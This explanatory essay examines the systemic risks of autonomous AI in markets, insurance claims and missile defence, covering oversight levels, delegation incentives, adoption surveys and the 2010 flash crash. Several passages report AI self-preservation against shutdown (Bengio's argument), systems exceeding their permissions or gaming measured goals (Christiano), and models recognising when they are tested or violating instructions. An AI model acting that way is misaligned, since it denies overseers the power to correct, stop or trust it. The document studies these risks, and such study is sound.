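# Autonomous AI Decisions in Markets, Healthcare and National Security: The Risks and the Safeguards

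## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An autonomous decision is one that takes effect without a person approving it first. Software has made such decisions for decades. Trading programs send orders to exchanges, insurers' systems settle routine claims, and some air-defence batteries can fire on an incoming missile by themselves. The much larger claim at issue is that a general AI acting without human intervention could change markets, access to healthcare and security decisions on a large scale before anyone could correct it.

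General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Beyond that, definitions vary. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, lists definitions that range from rivalling the human brain in complexity and speed to earning $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This makes autonomy part of the definition, so a system that could do anything but had to ask first would not count. The argument is easier to test if "general AI" refers only to ability.

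Even a system's ability is hard to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties and comparing them with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. An older scale, also from Google DeepMind, compares systems with adults who have the skill being tested. A system could pass the first test and fail the second, and researchers disagree about whether any current system qualifies as general AI.

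An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions through tools, such as a brokerage account, a payment system or a computer login. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends on what its tools let it do, from its autonomy, which is the extent to which its designers meant it to run without a user's involvement. A program that does sums in the background all day has high autonomy and almost no agency. An agent that has access to a bank's whole trading book but must ask before every order has high agency and almost no autonomy.

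### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches decisions take effect automatically and can intervene. A human out of the loop learns of the decision afterwards or, on the scale that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out for security software, does not learn of it at all.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
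|---|---|---|---|
| A trade | The program drafts an order and a trader sends it | The program sends orders while a trader watches and can halt it | The program trades overnight and the desk reads the record in the morning |
| An insurance claim | Software recommends a refusal and a reviewer signs it | Software refuses, and a reviewer watching the refusals can recall one | Software refuses, and nobody at the insurer looks unless the patient appeals |
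| A missile interception | The battery's computer proposes a target and an officer orders fire | The battery fires unless an officer vetoes it within seconds | The battery fires on whatever fits its criteria and the crew learns from the launch |

The same software could sit in any of the three columns, depending on a setting and a staffing decision. The middle column is broad, since a veto window of three seconds and one of three days both count as "on the loop".

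### Levels of capability, levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for remote-controlled undersea work. Most of the AGI debate now uses the version by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI".

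Their capability scale starts at Level 0, no AI. An Emerging system (Level 1) performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging but general, a rating that can't be used to judge today's systems.

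A separate scale covers autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to make it workable | Risks that Morris and colleagues attach to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill, disruption of established industries |
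| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow or Emerging general AI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Expert narrow or Competent general AI | Emotional attachment to machines, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides or does sub-tasks | Expert general AI | Mass displacement of labour |
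| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional general AI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues argue that capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy without determining it. People could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for a large company's own agents, applies the same rule. Reviewers consider an assessment of what an agent can do when they decide what level of autonomy to allow, but the assessment does not settle the decision.

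Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI, Level 5 on the autonomy scale, acts in line with human wishes and knows when to consult a person. The danger in the present argument comes from systems that have Level 5 authority but lack those qualities. The scale's capability column is a forecast of when each arrangement would succeed. Institutions can still try an arrangement before then, and can even hand full authority to quite crude software.

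That second feature also makes it less reassuring that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define agents, states. The survey's top level of autonomy is a system that performs *all* tasks without oversight or control. A claims program that refuses treatment with no reviewer is far below that level but still makes autonomous decisions.

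### The argument in five premises

1. AI systems become capable enough to do the work of traders, claims reviewers and military staff.
2. These systems receive the authority to act without prior approval, or acquire it.
3. Their decisions are fast, numerous and alike.
4. Some of the decisions are wrong, or serve ends other than those of the people who bear the results.
5. Nobody notices or reverses those decisions in time.

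Therefore harm reaches the scale of a whole system: a market, a population's access to treatment, the security of a state.

The claim partly survives without premise 1, because weak software with real authority can still do damage, as any badly written trading program can. But the risk would be less widespread. A narrow system works only where somebody has installed it for a particular purpose, and a poor system gives its owner little reason to trust it with more. Capability matters mostly because it supports the next two premises. It gives institutions a reason to delegate, though competitive pressure may give them another, and it lets one product replace many different ones.

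Without premise 2, the AI is an adviser, and its bad advice does harm only when people act on it. This protects against harm if people check the advice, but it offers little protection if they approve whatever appears on the screen, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

Premise 3 distinguishes a large number of personal misfortunes from a systemic event, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 1,000 institutions each run a system with a 1 per cent chance of serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail on a typical day, and half of them will almost never fail on the same day. Now suppose that all 1,000 run the same model and fail on the same inputs. The long-run average is still ten failures a day, but every system fails on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. An inspector who looked only at the average error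 rate could not tell the two cases apart.

Without premise 4, fast and uniform decisions would be good. But people also make wrong decisions and serve their own interests, so premise 4 alone is no argument against machines. Human traders panic together, and human reviewers refuse claims they should have paid. Anyone who makes the argument has to show that automation causes more harm in total than people did when they were in charge. That depends mostly on the premises that automated decisions are alike and that mistakes are corrected late.

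Premise 5 limits the size of the harm. In the simplest case

*H = r × q × h × T*

where *r* is the number of decisions per day, *q* the share that are wrong, *h* the harm from each wrong one, and *T* the number of days until somebody stops the process. An insurer whose system handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them will have turned away 6,000 patients if the fault lasts 30 days, and 200 if a supervisor catches it after one. The formula fails in two cases that matter a great deal. In a market, one sale lowers the price that triggers the next, so harm grows faster than *T*. In missile defence, a single launch at the wrong aircraft may be the entire harm, and no value of *T* is short enough to take it back.

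Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises would produce a figure that means little (about 17 per cent if each premise is 70 per cent likely). The premises are not independent, since capability makes delegation more likely. Thousands of separate deployments will also test them, and the conclusion needs only one deployment, or one cluster of similar ones, to satisfy all five.

### Four routes to harm

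Discussions of autonomous AI often run together four different ways in which things go wrong.

One risk is that a single system makes an error. For example, a trading agent might misread a quantity, a claims model might misread a diagnosis code, or a radar classifier might mistake an airliner for a missile. In each case, the owner did not intend the result and would fix the error as soon as they found out.

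Correlated behaviour, in which many systems act alike at the same time, can occur without error, when each system does what its owner asked. A fund that sells into a falling market may be protecting its clients well, but if every fund's system decides to sell in the same minute, the market has no buyers. Engineers who examined any one of those systems would find no fault in it.

A system may also pursue a goal its owners did not set, for instance because its training rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. Such a system may exceed its permissions, and it becomes more dangerous as its performance improves.

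In the last route, people in an institution use a machine to avoid responsibility. Managers might choose a tool because it refuses more claims, then tell patients that the algorithm decided. The software works as intended and need not be sophisticated. Feng and colleagues report a worry among scholars that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems grow more autonomous, which would suit managers who want to avoid blame.

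The standard categories do not separate these well. METR sorts the severe risks of AGI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Simple error and unwanted goals both count as malfunctions, although they call for different remedies, and an insurer that uses its software to deflect blame has no obvious place. A more accurate model reduces error, but it does not change the manager's motive or reduce correlated behaviour, and it could make correlated behaviour worse if every firm then buys the most accurate model. Morris and colleagues expect a similar trade-off as capability rises. They think Expert AGI would probably reduce the risk of incorrectly executed tasks but bring economic disruption, and they place the concern about systems deceiving their operators mainly at higher capability levels.

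### Who has made the argument

The closest published version of the claim is a single slide in *Artificial Intelligence in Economic and Financial Policy Making* (Uuk, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Uuk gives four premises. The first is that critical systems such as finance, healthcare and infrastructure adopt AI widely. The second is that human-managed society has already increased large risks such as nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The third is that an AI-managed society may run higher risks because of autonomous decision errors, unintended consequences, and high centralisation and connectivity. The fourth is that combined failures can then amplify to a systemic level. Uuk concludes that AI "could" pose systemic risks.

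One strength of the argument on Uuk's slide is that it requires only widespread adoption of AI, not AGI. But none of its four premises concerns correction. If supervisors reliably caught failures early, all four could be true and the conclusion would still not follow. The premise about human-managed society is also odd support for the conclusion. Uuk presumably means that complex societies generate large risks, but a reader could as easily take the record of human management as a reason to try something else.

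In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal does better if it continues to exist, so self-preservation can emerge as a sub-goal that nobody specified. Such a system would have reason to make itself hard to switch off. He adds that no highly reliable technique exists for guaranteeing safe behaviour, and that the commercial and military value of agents gives companies and states a strong incentive to build them anyway. In terms of the five premises, Bengio describes how the AI itself would prevent people from correcting it.

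The reasoning shows that self-preservation would be useful to an agent with long-range aims. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question, and his essay, written when OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 was new, had little evidence on it. Three of the four threats he lists are mainly about people who use AI: hostile actors, election manipulators, and whoever controls the first superintelligence. Only the fourth, loss of control to rogue AI, is about autonomous decisions. By February 2026 his emphasis had moved closer to deployed systems. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a summary of a conference session, he singled out agents that run for long periods, hold credentials and internet access, and interact with one another.

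A third version comes from an expert panel convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents that does not speak for the United Nations. Headlines such as NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless attribute the warning to the UN itself. The panel warned that AGI "could autonomously execute harmful actions beyond human oversight". The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists the panel's proposed remedies: a General Assembly session on AGI, a global observatory, a certification system, and consideration of a UN convention and an agency. The panel's chair, Glenn (2026), mentions finance and healthcare, but as targets of cyberattacks "launched by or with the aid of AGI", which is a different danger from an insurer putting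 an AI in charge of claims.

None of the three states all five premises. They are not independent of one another either, since Bengio sat on Glenn's panel. Bengio also co-chairs the separate scientific panel that the General Assembly established in 2025, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) carries more weight because it records a broad consensus among those members. They found that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating.

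### From today's systems to a general one

Nearly all the available evidence concerns systems that are narrower or weaker than the one in the claim. Some of it still transfers well, because software is easy to copy and acts faster than a committee can meet, whatever its intelligence. Insurers will also still want to cut costs, and commanders will still want to fire first. Where harm came from how the software was used and overseen, there is little reason to expect a more capable model to be safer under the same conditions. If simple programs can cause a crash or a wave of unjust refusals, these harms don't require general intelligence, so the evidence on correlated behaviour and evasion of responsibility transfers best.

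A 2023 model's errors are poor evidence of how often a system that outperforms nine in ten skilled adults would err, so critics who cite many such errors may be overstating the danger from general AI. AI will probably also gain some capabilities before others. Morris and colleagues point out that the order matters, since a system could become strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. Burnell and colleagues treat speed and propensities (what a system tends to do, including its willingness to take risks) as separate from cognitive ability. A perfect AGI score could therefore leave open how fast a system acts and towards what ends, which premises 3 and 4 cover.

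Other properties would be new, or nearly so. Today a trading algorithm and a claims model may share no code, data or supplier, but a general system could do both jobs, and any flaw in it could then affect both. Wagner (2025), a risk consultant, forecasts that AGI will be new in its ability to combine military, economic and health data that institutions now analyse separately, which he thinks brings opportunities for stability as well as risks. The ability to plan far ahead and to model its own supervisors would also matter. The United Nations panel reports that leading systems are already getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in an evaluation weaker evidence of good behaviour in a bank.

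Harm from a narrow system therefore shows that a general system could cause harm in the same way, unless its greater competence would prevent it. A narrow system's clean record is much weaker evidence that a general system would be safe, because a narrow system cannot plan around its supervisors.

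## Will institutions hand over decisions of this weight?

The simplest way for an AI system to gain authority over a brokerage account, a claims queue or a weapon is for an institution to grant it. Institutions already delegate decisions from boards to managers and from managers to clerks. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, compared the use of AI agents to this kind of delegation in a speech in November 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall thought AI agents might bring a "new age of delegation", but that the central difficulty, an agent whose aims differ from those of the person it acts for, was an old one.

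### Why remove the person?

Cost is the most obvious reason for institutions to hand over decisions. An insurer that receives 10,000 requests a day and spends ten minutes on each needs about 208 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Software that decides the requests on its own saves most of that payroll.

Speed matters more where an opportunity or a threat is brief. A trader who must approve each order may find that the price has moved, and the crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to decide. Volume matters too. If agents take thousands of small actions an hour, nobody can read them all, let alone think about them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every agent action, according to *Agents of Change, Indeed*, an opinion post by rationals that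 quotes her speech.

Competition adds to all of these pressures. A bank would want agents because they can act quickly. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, who said that agents bring new risks mainly because they can do things "at pace".

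### Two banks and an approval desk

A small example with invented figures shows how competition can remove human approval even when everyone would rather keep it. Two banks, A and B, each use an AI agent to send payments for business customers, and staff at each bank approve every payment first. Each bank makes £10 million a year from the service. A bank that removes approval

- saves £2 million in wages;
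- takes £3 million of profit from a slower rival, if the rival still has an approval desk;
- loses £1 million a year to its own agent's errors;
- costs the other bank £3 million, because misdirected payments have to be untangled at both ends and customers lose confidence in the whole service.

| Profit in £ million | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
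| **A removes approval** | A 14, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps approval, A makes £14 million by removing it and £10 million by keeping it. If B removes approval, A makes £8 million by removing it too and £4 million by keeping it. A therefore gains £4 million by removing approval whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both remove it and make £8 million each, though each would have made £10 million if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the banks can end up in it even if neither is reckless or misinformed.

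Let *s* be the saving, *m* the profit taken from the rival, *l* the error cost that falls on the bank itself and *k* the error cost that falls on the other bank. One bank gains by removing approval when *s + m > l*. If both remove it, both are worse off when *l + k > s*. Neither condition includes the customers' own losses, and the second also omits *m* because the two banks together gain nothing when customers move between them.

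Liability changes the result only if it raises *l* by a large amount. Suppose a court makes each bank compensate the other in full. That moves £3 million from *k* to *l*, but each bank still gains £1 million by removing approval. A bank does better to keep the desk only when it expects to pay more than £5 million in total, which here would mean compensating customers as well. If victims win compensation for only half of the harm, the awards must be twice as large to have the same effect.

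Four British regulators said in a joint statement on personal AI agents that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, Legal 500 reported. The FCA also plans to hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing, Rusu told Reuters. It is less clear who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The Financial Policy Committee identified unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

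A regulator could also require human approval. In the example, an expected fine above £4 million would be enough to make the banks comply, provided the rule covered both. But regulators may not want such a rule. According to HK01's news report *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026), Hong Kong's securities regulator says controls should match an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not demand human approval of every output or action.

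Customers who value review could make *m* negative, since the faster bank would then lose business. Some evidence suggests that they do value it. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* (2026) covers a survey of 4,050 consumers and 450 financial providers in nine European markets, commissioned by Signicat, which sells digital identity services. While 95 per cent of the providers planned to support applications from authorised agents, only 6 per cent of the consumers would let an AI open a savings account from start to finish. But Signicat asked about an AI acting in the customer's own name, not one working for the bank. Most customers can't see whether anyone at a bank checks its software, so they can't choose a bank on that basis.

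The banks might also restrain each other over time. If each threatens to remove approval permanently once the other does, a bank that removes it first gains 4 that year but loses 2 in every later year. Both can therefore profitably keep approval as long as they value next year's profit at two-thirds or more of this year's. The threat works only if each bank can tell what the other is doing, and it becomes harder to sustain among fifty banks.

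Finally, there may be no dilemma. If agents' mistakes are so expensive that *l* is already above 5, it is in each bank's own interest to keep its desk. Much of the wider disagreement about delegation is over whether agents' mistakes are usually that expensive.

### Loss of control by instalments

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a long series of delegations could go wrong. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but many important goals are hard to measure. A police force can more easily train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. At first, the system lowers reported crime by preventing crime. As it improves, it finds ways to reduce reports without making people safer. People see good figures and hand over more decisions. Eventually they have trouble working out what is going wrong, because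 they depend on similar systems to tell them. Christiano also describes a more abrupt scenario, in which some systems seek influence for its own sake and many fail together, but the slow decline could happen without it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the slow version, in which people can lose influence without anyone seizing power or any AI system deceiving them. Its premise is that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both have reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, alongside this dependence. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in one role after another, firms that keep people in those roles lose ground to firms that don't. A government that draws its revenue from automated companies has less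 to fear from a strike. Those companies can then use their wealth to weaken the rules, which permits more substitution.

The payoff table shows why one bank would take one such step. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires that these steps accumulate across the economy, and that people lose the means to reverse them before they see the need. The second requirement is the weaker one, because governments have taken back powers they once left to companies, often after a scandal, and an electorate losing its economic importance can still vote for some time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic, cultural and political influence support each other, so losing one makes it harder to repair the others. That's plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

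### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and say that adoption depends on how fast organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where errors are costly, because institutions and regulators demand evidence in those settings. They also argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their account implies that *l*, in the notation above, is large.

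Narayanan and Kapoor count auditing a system, monitoring it and restricting what it may do as forms of control, so a person need not approve every action. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of such tasks. They accept that competition can lead firms to neglect safety, but they see this as a familiar problem that regulators should deal with sector by sector.

A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument can reply that it survives slow adoption, because it depends on whether authority keeps moving to AI and whether it ever comes back. Monitoring may also become a formality once the staff who understood the work have gone. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that slow adoption gives people time to see failures and respond, so delegation need not run in one direction. Both sides should therefore care about what institutions do after an agent makes a serious mistake. The normal-technology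 view becomes considerably stronger if they usually withdraw the agent's authority, and weaker if they usually just add a monitoring dashboard and let the agent continue.

### What the adoption surveys count

The most detailed figures for British finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey it has run with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which asked about agents. A firm could report more than one kind of agent, so the shares overlap.

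| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | In the loop |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Mostly on or out of the loop |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with approval for certain actions | 22% | In the loop for those actions only |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | On or out of the loop |

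An agent that acts within preset rules can also make many autonomous decisions, so the relevant figure is nearer 46 per cent than 2 per cent. Headlines understandably stressed the 2 per cent, which is only about two of the 105 firms.

Firms still use agents mostly for low-stakes work. Productivity tools and coding agents were the most common types, and no more than 9 per cent of firms expected to be using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. This pattern, which does not extend to conventional trading algorithms, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction well. Breeden (2026) had reached a similar view in April, writing in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though the risk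 could rise rapidly. Business Quarter reports that by November the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

However, the percentage of firms that let AI make decisions is a poor guide to the percentage of decisions that AI makes. The ten respondents with the most systems accounted for 62 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of those ten gave an agent control of payments, the percentage of firms doing so would barely change.

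Other surveys seem to show far more delegation, or far less, mainly because they ask different questions. The much-quoted figure of 52 per cent, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is the share of firms "already experimenting with agentic AI", according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). That could include a bank with one pilot project that never touches a customer's money. The rationals post nevertheless treats the 52 per cent as a majority "already converted".

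At the other extreme, CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy. That is 58 per cent of all the firms, compared with the 2 per cent that reported broad autonomy in the British survey. "Autonomy" almost certainly means different things in the two surveys. Figures differ even within Hong Kong. The city's securities regulator found that 30 per cent of the institutions it asked used agentic AI, while a research centre that surveyed financial institutions there in the same year found 13 per cent, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* (2026). The regulator had asked 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates, which may explain part of the gap.

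Counts of retail trading accounts with an AI agent attached don't measure how much authority institutions hand over, because the customer grants the authority. They also count a £50 account the same as a £5 million one, and may include agents that never place an order. Such a count could rise quickly without any bank changing its approval rules, although enough small accounts trading alike could still move a price.

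Outside finance, institutions may be less reluctant. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a consultancy's press release on a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, reports that 41 per cent of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21 per cent let them initiate financial transactions. Almost all reported an agent error or near miss in the past year. EY did not measure how serious these were, and its figures do not show whether any organisation withdrew an agent's authority afterwards. The figures do suggest that organisations with better controls delegate more, though EY notes that this is a correlation. Among the 6 per cent of organisations that could monitor most of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54 per cent trusted agents with financial transactions without prior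 approval, compared with 33 per cent of the rest.

Monitoring is also where British firms look weakest. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the full-survey respondents had firmwide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. *AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. Many institutions now do less than Narayanan and Kapoor's model of control requires.

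Banks have adopted AI quickly but have held back the authority to make decisions. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, made up 17 per cent of AI use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In a survey two years later, generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems. The categories and respondents differ between the two surveys, but the change is large.

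Whether institutions remain cautious depends partly on why they are cautious now. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, reports that firms' own risk departments slowed deployment, partly because they lacked AI skills and partly because they wanted to prove compliance. In EY's survey, 55 per cent of leaders named agents' reliability or judgement among their three main barriers. Fear of liability can persist even as the software improves, but doubt about reliability will fade as agents get better, and a general AI would be much better. Present caution is therefore weak evidence of how institutions would treat a general AI, unless the law keeps firms liable for errors in the decisions they delegate.

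### What 272 experts expected

Forecasts show how specialists weigh this danger against others, though they cannot replace that evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts assessed 24 risks for the period to 2030, over three rounds in late 2025. They rated each risk's severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the probability that it would lead to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

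Competitive dynamics, the risk that a race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for first in severity. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if institutions carried on as usual. The same logic applies to the two banks, but this estimate concerns AI companies and governments, so it supports the argument about delegation only by analogy.

AI misalignment, multi-agent risks and governance failure were not among the five most severe risks or the panel's five most common top concerns. Misalignment, the study's closest category to loss of control, still had about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 9 per cent if institutions took pragmatic precautions. Even with precautions, the chance was at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI, which resembles the slow handover more closely than any race does, ranked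 20th for severity but 8th among the top concerns.

With precautions, the experts' estimated probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell especially far, to 7 per cent. Perhaps they thought races were manageable, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Saeri and colleagues warn that higher starting figures have further to fall, and that the experts may have imagined different precautions because the questionnaire described them in a single sentence.

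The probabilities are averages of opinion, and the experts gave them only for risks in their own field. The threshold also suits finance poorly, because stock markets can lose $100 billion in value on an ordinary bad day. A financial "catastrophe" might therefore be far less grave than a million deaths, depending on which losses an expert counted. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the results.

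The panel judged finance and national security to be among the three most vulnerable sectors, and rated healthcare highly vulnerable to overreliance. It considered users and the affected public the most exposed to harm, and gave most of the responsibility for preventing it to AI developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, since developers who slow down are put at a disadvantage while the safety benefits go to everyone else.

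## How could autonomous agents destabilise markets and banks?

The best-documented case of trading programs destabilising a market is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, years before language models could trade. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators that oversee futures and share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of its summary, which describes the fall almost second by second.

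### The flash crash

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Traders use it to bet on, or insure against, movements in the whole market. Investors were already anxious about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program whose only rule was to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, because its staff entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time. This time it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

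High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's volume. The fund's program counted all of that volume when it calculated how much to sell next, so it sold faster.

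A simplified calculation shows when such a loop sustains itself. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times in the next minute as fast traders pass it on. One extra contract of volume makes the program sell 0.09 more contracts, which creates 0.09*n* contracts of new volume. If *n* is 5, the effect shrinks to 45 per cent of its size with each round. If *n* is 12, it grows by 8 per cent a round, even without new sellers or bad news, because the rule increased sales when volume rose, whether or not there were more buyers.

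In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, this pause starts when a cascade of orders would push the price outside a range set by the exchange, which was six index points for this contract. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price. Buyers came back, the price steadied when trading resumed, and it soon began to rise.

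The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold roughly 40,000 more by about 2:51, while prices rose rapidly. It was selling more than twice as fast as it had during the fall, but more buyers were now willing to trade. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. They also found that the fast traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days.

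The five-second pause did not protect individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. This was a sensible precaution for one firm, but when many firms stopped together, the buyers disappeared. Some staff switched to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 p.m., but an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price still bore the loss.

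The flash crash is strong evidence that fast programs with no intelligence can turn one large sale into a market failure. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can correct such a failure in time, because an automatic brake stopped the fall in futures less than 14 minutes after the sale began, and the main indices finished the day about 3 per cent down. But the exchange had installed that brake in advance, and it worked on a market with a single venue and a price everyone could see.

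### Why a thousand traders can act like two

A market full of AI agents might be safer than the market of 2010 if the agents differed enough for one agent's odd purchases to offset another's odd sales. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this offsetting goes when the traders are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

They divide each agent's order into two parts. The first responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If an asset is worth $120 and its price is $100, the agent should buy, which pushes the price towards $120. The remainder, which isn't necessarily a mistake, reflects everything else that affects the order, such as a recent price trend, a shortage of cash or a news story.

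Let the remainder have variance *σ²* for each agent, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between two agents' remainders. The average over *N* agents has a variance equal to the sum of *N* individual variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N²*:

*Var = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

The first term shrinks as more agents join the market. The second, *ρσ²*, stays the same regardless of the number of agents. Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor. Their panel of models had a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, so *ρ* was about 0.48.

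| Number of models | Variance if they were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
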